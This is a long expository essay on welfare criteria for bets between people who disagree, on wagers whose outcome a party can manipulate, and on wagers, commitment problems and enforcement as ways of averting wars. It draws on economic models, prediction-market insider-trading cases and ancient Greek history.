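Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a test that deals with bets directly. One arrangement *No-Betting-Pareto dominates* another if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone whom the change affects prefers the new arrangement, given their own beliefs.
- There is some single belief such that, if all of them held it, they would all still prefer the new arrangement.

Ann and Bill's bet fails the second condition. If they shared a belief, any expected gain for Ann would be an equal expected loss for Bill. Every bet between people whose holdings were certain beforehand fails for the same reason, provided they are neutral or averse to risk.

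A deal can pass the test even if the parties disagree. In another example from the same paper, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is 30%. The profit will be $10 million if the company succeeds, and Barry puts up $1 million in return for half of it. He expects to gain 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. The deal passes because both would still want it if they both held Barry's belief, or if they both held Agnes's.

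An outsider can check the second condition without knowing what anyone believes, because any single belief under which everyone gains will do, even one that nobody holds. This also makes the condition easy to abuse. The parties can get a bet to pass by adding a scenario in which it makes everyone rich, even if they all consider that scenario impossible. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge the problem but prefer not to exclude beliefs that give weight to such scenarios, because people who disagree may all be wrong.

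Brunnermeier and colleagues consider only the parties' own beliefs and mixtures of them. They call an outcome *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would benefit at least one party and harm none. The alternative may differ for each belief.

Their example is a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Each was 90% sure of his answer, and the loser would pay the winner $100. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would replace it for $50. Each therefore expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. If Stiglitz's belief is correct, the bet transfers an average of $80 from Wilson to him and destroys a pillow, so both would do better on average if Wilson paid him $80 directly. If Wilson's belief is correct, both would do better if Stiglitz paid Wilson $80. For any weighted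 average of the two beliefs, some direct payment is better for both than the bet.

If the pillow were not ruined, a bet between two risk-neutral people would not be belief-neutral inefficient, because it would only move money between them. If they were risk-averse and had risk-free incomes, the bet would be belief-neutral inefficient, because replacing it with a fixed payment equal to its average payoff would leave both better off.

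The criterion sometimes gives no answer. If Wilson believed that the pillow was poisonous and that destroying it would therefore benefit the public, the bet would be a net benefit under his belief but a net harm under Stiglitz's.

The two tests also differ on bets that people have already agreed to. The belief-neutral test implies that Stiglitz and Wilson should leave the pillow alone. The No-Betting-Pareto test does not rank the bet above no bet, because no shared belief supports it, or no bet above the bet, because both men want to bet.

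### Are people entitled to bet on their own beliefs?

One reply to both tests is that people are entitled to act on their own beliefs. In Savage's theory, a person's probabilities are part of a description of their preferences. Simsek grants that the ordinary Pareto standard is arguably the right one if people's beliefs differ because of their experience and not because of mistakes. Morris's comparison of probabilities with tastes supports the same conclusion, since Anna may not need to justify a prior of 50% if nobody needs to justify liking fish.

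Brunnermeier and colleagues do not really contest this. Their criterion applies when an outsider knows that some beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, and they set aside genuine differences in priors. There is some evidence that ordinary investors' beliefs are distorted. Simsek cites a study by Barber and Odean in which the US households that traded most often earned over 5 percentage points a year less than the market.

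Gilboa and colleagues do contest it. The agents in their examples satisfy Savage's main axioms and may have different priors, so none of them is irrational. But Gilboa and colleagues deny that probabilities are purely subjective, because people argue about them and try to convince one another, which would make little sense if probabilities were only a matter of taste.

This is a good reason not to count Ann's and Bill's expected gains as if they were real goods, but a weaker reason to stop the bet. Judged by any single belief, the bet can't make both of them better off, but it can't make both worse off either if they are risk-neutral. Someone who wants to prevent a bet needs a further objection, such as the destruction of the pillow, the death of a duellist, or the added risk to people who dislike risk.

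One could also object that the bettors are staking what belongs to others. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for restrictions most compelling for pension funds and other institutions that manage people's savings. A government that stakes a province on a weapons test is in a similar position. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a different way to assess restrictions, using a criterion that ranks whole market structures when beliefs differ, including markets with borrowing limits or transaction costs.

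### A wager instead of a settlement, or instead of a war

Whether A and B gain from a wager depends on what they would otherwise do. In the 100-point dispute, each believes it has a 70% chance of winning a war that would reduce each side's payoff by 10 points. Each also believes it has a 65% chance of winning a wager on a proxy event, in which the winner gets 90 points and the loser gets 10. The table shows the expected payoffs for A and B, first under their own beliefs and then under various beliefs that both might share.

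| Beliefs | Equal split (A, B) | Wager (A, B) | War (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's own | 50, 50 | 62, 62 | 60, 60 |
| Both think the odds are even | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |
| Both share A's beliefs | 50, 50 | 62, 38 | 60, 20 |
| Both share B's beliefs | 50, 50 | 38, 62 | 20, 60 |

Compared with an equal split, the wager is a pure bet. Both sides want it, but A can gain only if the event has more than a 50% chance of favouring A, and B only if that chance is below 50%. It therefore fails the No-Betting-Pareto test. As with the duel, both sides also want war, but no shared belief can justify it. War fails the test by a wider margin than the wager because it leaves the two sides with only 80 points between them.

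The wager passes the test when compared with war. Each side expects 62 points from the wager and 60 from war, so both prefer the wager. They would also both prefer it if they thought the odds were even, or if they both held A's beliefs or both held B's. Under any shared belief, their combined gain is the 20 points they would have lost by fighting. Their own expectations of 62 points each add up to 124, which is 24 more than the prize, and those extra 24 points exist only because they disagree.

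An equal split would save the same 20 points, but A and B would both reject it in favour of war. War is inefficient by the belief-neutral test, because for every belief some fixed division would be better for both. By A's beliefs, war gives A 60 points and B 20, so a division of 70 to 30 is better for both. By B's beliefs, a division of 30 to 70 is better for both. But A and B, each using their own beliefs, would not both accept any single division, whereas they would both accept the wager.

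If each side gave itself only a 55% chance of winning the war, both would prefer an equal split to fighting. A wager would then replace a settlement, not a war, and the case for it would be no better than the case for Ann and Bill's bet.

Risk aversion gives A and B a reason to keep the wager small. In the earlier case where each is risk-averse and has 100 points of its own, war is worth about 52 points to each. A wager that gives the winner 60 points and the loser 40 is worth about 53, which is enough to prevent the war. But the terms A and B like best give the winner 95 points and the loser 5, and each values that wager at 57.

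An observer who shares A and B's attitude to risk but thinks the odds are even would value the smaller wager at 49.7 points to each side, almost as much as an equal split. The same observer would value the larger wager at 43 points and war at 31. A mediator who wanted peace at the least risk would therefore recommend the smaller wager, but one whose fee rose with the gains that A and B expected would recommend the larger, for the same reason that Simsek's market maker profits from the riskiest assets.

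## Wagers whose outcome the parties can influence

The wagers between A and B have so far depended on events that neither side could influence. Such events are hard to find, because a contract can only depend on something an outsider can check. A may believe that its army is steady and B may doubt it, but no arbitrator can verify steadiness. The two sides have to bet on something visible that depends on it, such as the result of an exercise. A can then rehearse for the exercise, and B can try to disrupt it.

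*A Mechanism-Design Approach to Speculative Trade* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2007) works out how large a bet can be when it is on what one of the parties will later do. *Bargaining over bets* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2009) extends the model to outcomes that both parties can affect.

### A bet between partners

The 2009 model has two periods. In the first, the parties have different priors about an unknown state of the world and may sign a bet. In the second, both learn the state and then play a game whose payoffs depend on the state and on both parties' actions. They cannot prove the state to an outsider, so the bet can only set payments for outcomes that an outsider can verify. Whatever one party receives, the other pays.

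Eliaz and Spiegler illustrate the model with a team of two. Suppose Anna and Ben plan a catering business that will open only if both put in the work. The work costs each partner 6 (amounts here are in thousands of euros), and the business will earn each 10 if demand is good and 2 if it is weak. Both will know the demand before they start work, but outsiders will see only whether the business opens. Without a bet, each partner's payoffs are as follows.

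| Demand | Both work | This partner shirks | Only this partner works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| Weak | −4 | 0 | −6 |

If demand is weak, neither partner works, because each does better by shirking whatever the other does. If demand is good, each prefers to work as long as the other does. Both would still shirk if each expected the other to, but Eliaz and Spiegler assume that they coordinate on working. The business therefore opens exactly when demand is good, so Anna and Ben can bet on demand indirectly by betting on whether it opens.

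Suppose Anna thinks there is an 80% chance that demand will be good, and Ben thinks 30%. They agree that Ben will pay Anna 2 if the business opens and Anna will pay Ben 2 if it does not. Anna expects to gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and Ben expects to gain 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8.

They might want to raise both payments to 3. But if demand is good, Ben would then get 4 − 3 = 1 by working and 3 by shirking, so he would shirk. The business would never open. Anna can foresee losing 3 whatever the demand, so she refuses the larger bet.

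Ben loses 4 if he shirks in a good market, so he will work only if the bet pays him at most 4 more when the business fails than when it opens. If the loser of the bet pays the winner 2, the difference is exactly 4, and Ben is just willing to work. The partners' combined expected gain from the bet is this amount multiplied by the difference between their probabilities, or 4 × 0.5 = 2. If they were risk-neutral and could bet on demand itself, they would want to raise the stakes without limit.

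Anna has the opposite temptation, since she would like the business to open even if demand is weak. She cannot open it alone, so this does not limit the bet. If she could, what she would lose by doing so would also cap the stakes. In a model with only two verifiable outcomes, the stakes cannot exceed what the party betting against an outcome would lose by preventing it or what the party betting on it would lose by bringing it about, whichever is lower.

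In another of Eliaz and Spiegler's examples, the second of these costs limits the size of the bet. Suppose two firms compete to supply one machine, which will cost 6 or 10 to build, whichever firm builds it. Competition drives the price down to the cost, so the firms can bet on the cost by betting on the price. If the cost turns out to be 10, the firm that bet on a low price can still win by offering the machine for 6 and losing 4 on the sale. The other firm cannot force the price back up, so the bet cannot be for more than 4.

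Eliaz and Spiegler prove that such a limit always exists for two parties with a finite number of possible actions, provided that what outsiders can verify does not depend on the state. They also mention Yildiz's objection that, if priors reflect optimism, it is unclear why an optimist would be realistic about the other party's behaviour. For instance, Anna might underestimate Ben's temptation to shirk and accept a bet that ruins the business.

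### When each side's prior is private

So far, Anna and Ben have known each other's probabilities. If they don't, they need a procedure for finding the right bet, and each may misstate their own probability to get better terms.

Suppose Anna and Ben each write down a guess about whether the business will open, and if exactly one of them is right, the other pays that person 2. If Anna's probability that it will open is 80% and Ben's is 30%, she guesses that it will open and he guesses that it won't, which gives them the best possible bet. But if Ben's probability is 60%, both guess that it will open, because under this rule a person who is 60% sure makes the same guess as one who is certain. No money changes hands, although a bet with a payment difference of 4 would have given them a combined expected gain of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

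Eliaz and Spiegler show that finding the best bet is equivalent to the economic problem of dissolving a partnership. Two partners own shares in an asset, and each privately knows how much it is worth to them. They want the one who values it more to buy out the other, on terms that leave neither expecting to lose.

In the catering example, the asset is a right to receive 8 if the business opens. Before they bet, each partner holds half of it, since working in a good market makes each of them 4 better off than shirking. When Ben bets against the opening, he gives up his half. He does 4 worse on the bet if the business opens than if it doesn't, which cancels his 4 from the business and raises Anna's gain to 8. The best bet gives the whole asset to whichever partner thinks the opening is more likely.

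Sellers have a reason to overstate an asset's value, and buyers to understate it. An equal partner does not know in advance whether they will buy or sell, so lying in either direction may backfire. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer proved in 1987 that equal partners can arrange an efficient buyout whatever the distribution of their valuations. By the equivalence, Anna and Ben can always reach the best bet if manipulation costs them the same.

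Anna and Ben could bet on whether the business opens by holding a sealed-bid auction. The higher bidder wins the right to receive 4 from the other if it opens, and they share the proceeds equally. If all priors between 0 and 1 are equally likely, each should bid about 5.33 times their probability that it opens. Anna, at 80%, bids 4.27 and Ben, at 30%, bids 1.60. Anna wins and in effect pays Ben half her bid, 2.13. She expects to gain 0.8 × 4 − 2.13 = 1.07, and he expects to gain 2.13 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.93.

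Both parties must commit to the auction before they see the bids. If Anna's probability is 60% and Ben's is 50%, she wins and pays him 1.60 for a promise that he values at 2. Ben expected to gain 0.33 when he entered the auction, but after seeing the result he expects to lose 0.40. Two hostile governments might find it hard to hold each other to such terms.

Unequal costs of shirking make the best bet harder to reach. If shirking would cost Ben 4 but Anna only 1, Ben starts with 80% of the asset. He is much more likely to sell a large share than to buy one, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance that the business will open. Whether any procedure can still reach the best bet depends on the distribution of priors. If shirking costs Anna nothing, no procedure can reach it for every pair of priors.

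In the 2007 paper, only one party acts, so only that party's costs in the two states matter. Eliaz and Spiegler give the example of a fashion retailer who promises a supplier a penalty if its order falls below a certain quantity. The retailer may order more than it can sell to avoid the penalty. Ordering too much when demand is low leaves unsold stock, and ordering too little when demand is high loses sales. Agreement is easiest when these two mistakes cost the same. Earn-outs, which make part of a company's sale price depend on its later results, create a similar incentive.

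### Wagers between rivals

In the 100-point dispute, a bet on a test of A's untried weapon could be barely enough to keep the peace if A got 65 points when the weapon worked and 35 when it didn't, a gap of 30. If a party can manipulate the result, the gap must also be no larger than the number of points that party would have to give up to do so.

Suppose A can fake a successful test by giving up 20 points. It will do so whenever the weapon fails, because the fake earns it 30. B foresees that A will get 65 points in every case, leaving B only 35, so B prefers to fight. If A would lose 40 points by faking a success, and B would lose as many through sabotage, the original wager still works.

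If their priors are private, A and B may also fail to agree on a wager that would have prevented the war. A can probably make a working weapon fail a test with almost no effort, but it cannot as easily make a bad weapon pass. This corresponds to a partnership in which B owns the whole asset and A can only buy, and according to the 2007 paper, no procedure always reaches the best bet in that case. A will understate its confidence in the weapon to get a lower price, while B will exaggerate its own belief that the weapon works to get a higher one.

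Other events differ in how the parties could influence them and in what that would cost.

| Proxy event | How a party could influence it | Cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Size of A's arsenal | A builds or hides weapons | Cost of the weapons, less their value in a war |
| A's economic growth | A borrows and spends, or publishes false figures; B imposes sanctions | High for real growth, low for false figures |
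| Test of A's weapon | A chooses easy conditions; B sabotages the test | Depends on who runs and guards it |
| Election in a third country | Either side secretly funds a candidate | Cost of changing the result and risk of exposure |

Arms levels are an especially dangerous thing to bet on. If A expects to have more missiles next year than B expects it to have, the bet must pay A for a large arsenal. Suppose the extra missiles cost A 40 points but would be worth 25 points to it in a later war. Their net cost is only 15, so a bet that pays A 30 points more for a large arsenal than for a small one would lead A to build them, and B would face a stronger opponent. The opposite disagreement is more useful. If A says it will disarm and B doubts it, the bet pays A for a small arsenal and gives it another reason to keep its word, though A may still hide missiles.

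Growth also illustrates the difference between changing an event and changing its measurement. A government would have to spend a great deal to raise its growth rate by one percentage point, but its statistical office could simply report a higher figure.

### Neutral measurement, outside events and smaller stakes

A neutral body can make false reporting harder. In 2010 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, approved contracts on a film's opening-weekend earnings, with safeguards against this problem that are described in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026). An independent company with a reason to keep accurate data collected the figures. Traders with large positions who controlled the film's marketing budget, release date or number of screens had to tell the exchange about their decisions. Studios that traded had to keep the relevant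 departments apart, and employees who compiled the earnings could not trade.

A and B could similarly have inspectors choose the conditions of the weapons test, guard the site and publish the result. They would also need to define success in advance, since a missile that hits its target ten minutes late could otherwise start a new dispute. But inspectors could not stop A from building missiles to win a bet on the size of its arsenal, because the missiles would be real and the inspectors would have to count them.

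Betting on an event that neither party can influence would avoid the problem, but A and B are likely to disagree mostly about each other's armies, economies and leaders, which they can influence. Even the price of wheat may be open to influence if one of them is a large exporter.

Eliaz and Spiegler find that the cap can disappear if two parties bet on the action of a third. In their model, neither bettor can change that action, and the expected gains are large enough to pay the third party to act differently in each state. This solution works only if the bettors can't make secret payments. If A and B have 80 points at stake on a neighbouring government's decision, each has a reason to offer that government up to 80 points to decide in its favour.

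Smaller stakes reduce the temptation to manipulate a test, but they also reduce the gains from betting. If a party loses 10 points by manipulating a test, and each side gives itself a five in six chance of winning, a single wager with a gap of 10 adds only about 6.7 points to the combined value of a settlement, while A and B need 20 to prevent the war. They could instead bet on three separate tests with a gap of 10 each. With the same odds in every test, the three bets add 20 points, as much as one bet with a gap of 30. This works only if a party loses three times as much by manipulating all three tests as by manipulating one. Splitting the bet gives no protection if one bribed engineer could falsify all three.

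Fines can raise the cap, but only if B can collect them. If faking a test costs A 20 points, and A has a 50% chance of being caught and fined another 20, the expected cost of faking rises to 30, which is just enough for the original wager.

### Public bets on military action

Prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay if a stated event occurs, let people bet on military operations they know about or take part in. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an army soldier, over bets on the operation to capture the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, Van Dyke helped plan and carry out the operation and had access to classified information about it from around 8 December 2025. He allegedly opened an account on the prediction market Polymarket on 26 December and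 bet about $33,000 on outcomes such as US forces being in Venezuela, or Maduro being out of power, by the end of January. US forces captured Maduro on 3 January, and Van Dyke allegedly profited by about $410,000.

The CFTC also filed charges, its first for insider trading in event contracts (Axios, *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid*, 2026). Van Dyke asked the court to dismiss the indictment, and prosecutors opposed the request in August (ABC News, *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal*, 2026). His trial was due to begin on 7 December (Cohen, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, 2026).

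In a similar case, Israeli prosecutors indicted a military reservist and a civilian over Polymarket bets based on classified information, Michigan Public (2026) reported in February. The bets concerned Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the two allegedly earned $152,331 in total, according to JNS's *After secret briefing, IAF reservist allegedly told friend to bet*.

Both cases concern the use of secret information, and the US announcement does not accuse Van Dyke of changing the operation to win his bets. But a contract that pays only if an attack happens by a certain date would give an officer who controls the timing a reason to hurry. Such bets can also reveal plans. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, warned in October that foreign intelligence services can track bets by US personnel to anticipate movements, targets and timing (Stassis, 2026, *Pentagon cautions personnel against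 betting using insider information*).

Some events take almost no effort to manipulate. In September the CFTC warned prediction markets about bets on whether a person will say certain words or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, a speaker who loses nothing by saying or omitting a word could not make any sustainable bet on it.

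On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the rule lets the CFTC block such a contract after a review, which normally lasts 90 days, rather than banning them all automatically. The CFTC expects to find against the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination. It will consider factors including the risk of manipulation and of misuse of confidential information. If it issues no order by the end of the review, trading can continue.

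Under the June proposal for the rule, published in the Federal Register, a contract can involve violence without mentioning it. For example, a contract on whether Maduro is out of office by a certain date involves assassination, because an assassination would settle it. It would be acceptable on this point if it paid out only when he left for reasons such as electoral defeat, resignation or natural death. A contract on whether Iran's uranium enrichment facilities still function involves war unless its terms exclude military action.

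A and B would need to draft their own wager with the same care. If they bet on whether A's missile factory will still be running in a year, B could win by bombing it. They could agree that an attack voids the contract, but B might still sabotage the factory and make it look like an accident.

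## Whether the loser will pay

The wagers so far relied on an outside authority to make the loser pay. Hostile states usually have no such authority above them. The loser of a bet can refuse to hand over the prize and fight for it, so a wager prevents a war only if the loser would rather pay than fight.

### When both sides know the result

Before the event, a wager lets both sides expect a large share of the prize. Once they know the result, the wager is just a division of the prize, and each side compares its share with what it could get by fighting now.

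Write *V* for the prize, *x* for the points that the contract gives side 1, and *F*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> for the two fighting values at that moment. Side 1 keeps the agreement only if *x* is at least *F*<sub>1</sub>, and side 2 only if *V* − *x* is at least *F*<sub>2</sub>. Both can be true only if

*F*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *V*.

Suppose A and B bet on the price of wheat, with 90 points for the winner and 10 for the loser. Each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, so each values the bet at 62 points, compared with 60 for war. If A wins, B gets only 10 points under the contract but still expects 60 from a war, because neither side has learned anything about the two armies. B therefore fights. The same would happen after a coin toss. Any loser left with less than 60 points fights, and no division of the 100 points can give both sides the 60 they expect from war. A and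 B can foresee this, so the bet is worth no more to them than the war it leads to.

Now suppose that one of the armies is stronger and would win a war 80% of the time. Each side is five-sixths sure that its own army is the stronger one, so each puts its chance of winning at 70%, as with the untried weapon. They agree to hold a joint exercise that will show which army is stronger, and that the stronger side will then get 80 points and the other 20.

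After the exercise, the stronger side expects 80 − 10 = 70 points from a war and the weaker side expects 20 − 10 = 10. The contract gives each side 10 points more than that, so the loser pays. Before the exercise, each side expects 5/6 × 80 + 1/6 × 20 = 70 points from the contract and 60 from a war, so both sign.

Without an enforcer, the contract holds only if it gives the winner between 70 and 90 of the 100 points. A split of 65 for the winner and 35 for the loser would have been enough to prevent the war with an enforcer, but without one the winner would demand more, because it now expects 70 from fighting. If the winner took all 100 points, the loser would fight, because it expects 10 from fighting.

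The exercise must also be reliable. Suppose A and B agree on how often such an exercise identifies the stronger side, and each revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

| How often the test is right | Winner's fighting value | Loser's fighting value | Points for the winner that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 60 | 60 | none |
| 80% | 67 | 43 | none |
| 95% | 69 | 22.5 | 70 to 77 |
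| 100% | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 |

The test must be right at least 90% of the time, or slightly more. If it is less reliable, a loser that started out confident can blame bad luck and fight anyway.

Wars may end in a similar way, as they do in Smith and Stam's model. Sanchez-Pages reports in *Bargaining and Conflict with Incomplete Information* that about 65% of interstate wars end in a negotiated settlement, though some states may have settled because they were exhausted rather than because they had changed their minds.

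### War as a commitment problem

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell treats the inability to commit as a cause of war in its own right. He begins with indivisible prizes, such as a throne. Suppose the throne is worth 100 points to each of two claimants, and they agree that each has an even chance of winning a war. After the losses of war, each expects 40 points from fighting. If they draw lots instead, each expects 50. So there is an agreement that both prefer to war, even though the throne can't be divided. But the claimant who loses the draw has nothing, and can still fight for an expected 40.

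Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two litigants money only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) reports a laboratory game in which many losers of a non-binding coin toss accepted the result, although by the same logic none should have.

Unlike Powell's claimants, A and B disagree about the odds, so each would prefer a war it values at 60 points to a draw worth 50. They need a wager on something they disagree about, but the loser of that wager might also refuse to pay.

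Agreement about the odds is not always enough to prevent a war either, because the odds may change. Suppose both sides know that A has a 30% chance of winning a war now and will have a 60% chance next year. If they fight now, A expects 20 points and B expects 60. A would gladly give B 65 points forever to avoid a war. But next year A will expect 50 points from fighting and will not accept less, so B can count on no more than the other 50. If one year's income from the prize matters little, B does better by attacking now.

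Powell states the general condition for two sides who divide a stream of benefits over time. Let *B* be the value of the whole stream, *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> what each side could secure by fighting now, *M*<sub>1</sub>′ what side 1 could secure by fighting in the next period, and *δ* the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. They are certain to fight if

*δM*<sub>1</sub>′ − *M*<sub>1</sub> > *B* − (*M*<sub>1</sub> + *M*<sub>2</sub>).

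The left side measures how much stronger side 1 is becoming. The right side is what the two would save by not fighting. In the example, with *δ* close to 1, the shift is 50 − 20 = 30 points and the saving is 100 − 80 = 20.

A can do more to avert such a preventive war if it has money to pay B immediately. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, mentions loans and foreign aid. If A borrowed 15 points and paid them to B now, B would have 65 in total, including the 50 it could still count on later. That is more than the 60 it would get from war. A would keep 35 after repaying the loan, which is also more than it would get by fighting now. But the lender must have some way to make A repay.

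Two of Powell's other cases apply to the loser and the winner of a test. In the first, war affects the leaders who decide on it differently from their country. Suppose B has lost the test and can keep 20 of the 100 points at stake if there is no war. The party in power always takes three-quarters of what the country has, and the opposition takes the rest. If the government gives in, it will fall and receive only 5 points as the opposition. A war would destroy a fifth of the prize and give B a 20% chance of winning the remaining 80 points, so it is worth 16 points to the country, less than the 20 it could keep in peace. But if victory would keep the government in office, the war is worth 12 points to the government (three-quarters of 16), so it fights.

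In the second case, peace is expensive because A and B may each have to maintain an army for decades to stop the other from breaking the deal. If the armies cost more than 20 points in total, and a war would remove the need for them, A and B save nothing by keeping the peace. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely, and wondered whether the United States might have a duty to start a war at the best available moment.

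### When the payment changes the balance

If the stake is a source of strength, paying it weakens the loser. Suppose A and B agree that they are evenly matched, and each expects 40 points from war. A loses a bet and owes B a small piece of land that includes a mountain pass. Once B holds the pass, its chance of winning a war rises to 75% and it expects 65 points from fighting. B will then want at least 65 points, which leaves A with at most 35. A does better by refusing to hand over the land and fighting now for an expected 40.

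Powell gives Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 as examples of territory that was also a source of military power. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain grew more certain about Hitler's aims and less willing to make concessions. Learning about an opponent can therefore make a settlement less likely.

Giving up power does not always lead to war. In a model by Fearon that Powell re-examines, each concession makes the recipient slightly stronger, and the recipient then demands more. Each time, it demands just enough to leave the other side indifferent between conceding and fighting. If every concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the two sides never fight, although one keeps getting weaker. A sudden jump in the odds can start a war. In Powell's version, if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the jump must be at least 25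 percentage points to make war certain. A and B should therefore avoid staking fortresses or missiles, and if they have to stake land, they should transfer it in pieces too small to decide a war.

Payments can also make war less attractive. *Peace agreements without commitment* (Beviá and Corchón, 2009) studies two countries that know everything about each other and cannot sign binding treaties. One may give the other part of its wealth, and then either may declare war. In a war, each country decides how much to spend. Its chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and the winner takes all the remaining wealth.

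Suppose the rich country has 90 points and the poor one has 10, and neither can recover what it spends on a war. By their equations, the poor country would spend all 10 points and the rich one about 22. The poor country would have about a 32% chance of winning and an expected payoff of about 22 points, which is more than the 10 it has, so it attacks. If the rich country gives it 15 points, the poor country has 25 and expects exactly 25 from a war. It no longer gains by attacking, because it has more to lose and the rich country has less to take. The rich country keeps 75 points instead of the 47 it would expect from war.

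This remedy does not always work. If the countries started with 99 points and 1, the rich one would have to give up 24 points to satisfy the other. The rich country would keep 75 but expect 81 from fighting, so it would prefer war.

In the same model, a large enough bet would lead the loser to attack. Two countries with 50 points each would keep the peace, since each would expect only 25 from a war. If a bet left one with 90 points and the other with 10, the loser would attack, just as the poor country did. To prevent this, the bet must leave the loser with at least 25 points.

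Payments for peace have had mixed results. In one example from Beviá and Corchón, the emperor Justinian bought a five-year truce from Persia for 5,000 pounds of gold, and the truce held. Another treaty, of everlasting peace between the two empires, broke down in less than ten years. Rome paid the Gothic leader Alaric 5,000 pounds of gold and 30,000 pounds of silver to lift a siege, but he returned and sacked the city in 410.

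### The Battle of the Champions

Around 546 BC, Sparta and Argos tried to settle a war with a smaller fight. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), Sparta had occupied Thyrea, a border district that belonged to Argos, and the Argives marched out to defend it. The two armies agreed that 300 men from each side would fight and the winning side would own the land. Everyone else was to go home, so that neither army could step in if its champions were losing.

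By nightfall only three of the 600 men were alive, two Argives and a Spartan named Othryades. The two Argives thought they had won and ran home with the news. Othryades stripped the Argive dead of their armour, carried it to his camp and stayed at his post. The next day both armies returned to learn the result. The Argives said they had won because more of their men had survived. The Spartans replied that the two Argives had fled, while their own man had stayed on the field. The argument turned into a full battle, which Sparta won after heavy losses on both sides.

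The agreement did not define victory clearly enough, and nobody had the authority to interpret it. But even a clearer rule might not have saved the agreement. The champions had fought almost to a draw, which gave neither side much reason to change its mind about which army was stronger. If both sides had entered the contest believing they would win a full battle, they could still believe it afterwards. Herodotus wrote about a century later, and the story may have been embellished by then, but the events he describes are what one would expect after a contest that revealed little about the armies' strength.

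More than a century after the battle, Argos and Sparta were still negotiating over the same land. Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation), reports that the Argives asked for arbitration by a third state or a private person, and the Spartans refused. The envoys then drafted a fifty-year truce that let either city challenge the other to a battle for the district. Neither could do so while the other had a plague or a war, and the winners could not pursue the losers across the border. The Spartans at first thought the idea foolish, but accepted it because they wanted Argos as a friend. The Argive people still had to approve the draft.

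The clause dealt with two of the problems Powell describes. A city could not use a moment of weakness to issue its challenge, and the losers would give up the district but keep their own city. But the clause did not specify who would decide the winner.

Pausanias, in *Description of Greece* (1918 translation), says that Sparta and Argos went on fighting until Philip of Macedon forced the Spartans to stay within their original borders. In another passage, reproduced on the website Theoi, he says that the Argives of his time held Thyrea and claimed to have recovered it through arbitration. The translator dates the recovery to 338 BC, during Philip's reign. If that date is right, arbitration settled the dispute only once someone was strong enough to enforce it.

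### Ways to secure the payment

Without such an enforcer, A and B can try to make breaking the agreement expensive, most simply by requiring a deposit. In the bet on wheat, the loser has 10 points and expects 60 from fighting, so the agreement must make it lose at least another 50 if it attacks. Each side could place 50 points of its own wealth with a bank in a neutral country, and the bank would keep the deposit of whichever side attacked first.

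A and B need a wager even if they can post deposits. With an equal split, a deposit of 10 points from each side would keep the peace by reducing the value of fighting to 50 points for each. But neither side would sign that agreement, because each expects 60 points from a war before it hands over the deposit. Each side values the wager at 62 points, so it has a reason to sign, and the deposit then discourages the loser from fighting instead of paying.

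The bank would have to hold the deposits for as long as the two sides disagreed about the war. If it returned them after the payment, the loser could then attack. The bank would also need to be honest, out of reach of both armies and able to tell who had attacked first. A and B would need enough spare wealth to deposit. They cannot deposit a province, but neutral troops could occupy it until the result was known and then hand it to the winner.

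Rulers once secured treaties by handing over hostages, often their own relatives. A bank holding a deposit may be tempted to keep it, but a foreign king gains little by keeping another ruler's daughter after her father has paid. But a hostage does not bind a new ruler who cares less about the person. Factories and other investments in the rival's territory can serve a similar purpose, though the rival may want to keep them even after being paid.

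A and B could also ask a third state to guarantee the agreement by promising to join the war against whichever side broke it. If the loser of the wheat bet were certain that the guarantor would act, the intervention would need to make it lose 50 points. If it thought the chance was only 50%, the loss would need to be 100 points. The guarantor also has a commitment problem, because it may have promised to fight when it did not expect to have to.

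Reputation can help if the parties expect to make further agreements. A state that refuses to pay may find that nobody will bet with it again. But a state may also fear that paying will make it look weak and invite demands from others. Treisman (2004) uses a series of models to show that this fear can be misplaced. A state with several challengers and limited resources may need to give way to one of them so that it keeps enough strength to deter the rest. Treisman's examples are imperial Britain, which made successful concessions, and Spain under Philip IV, which tried to build a reputation for toughness and failed.

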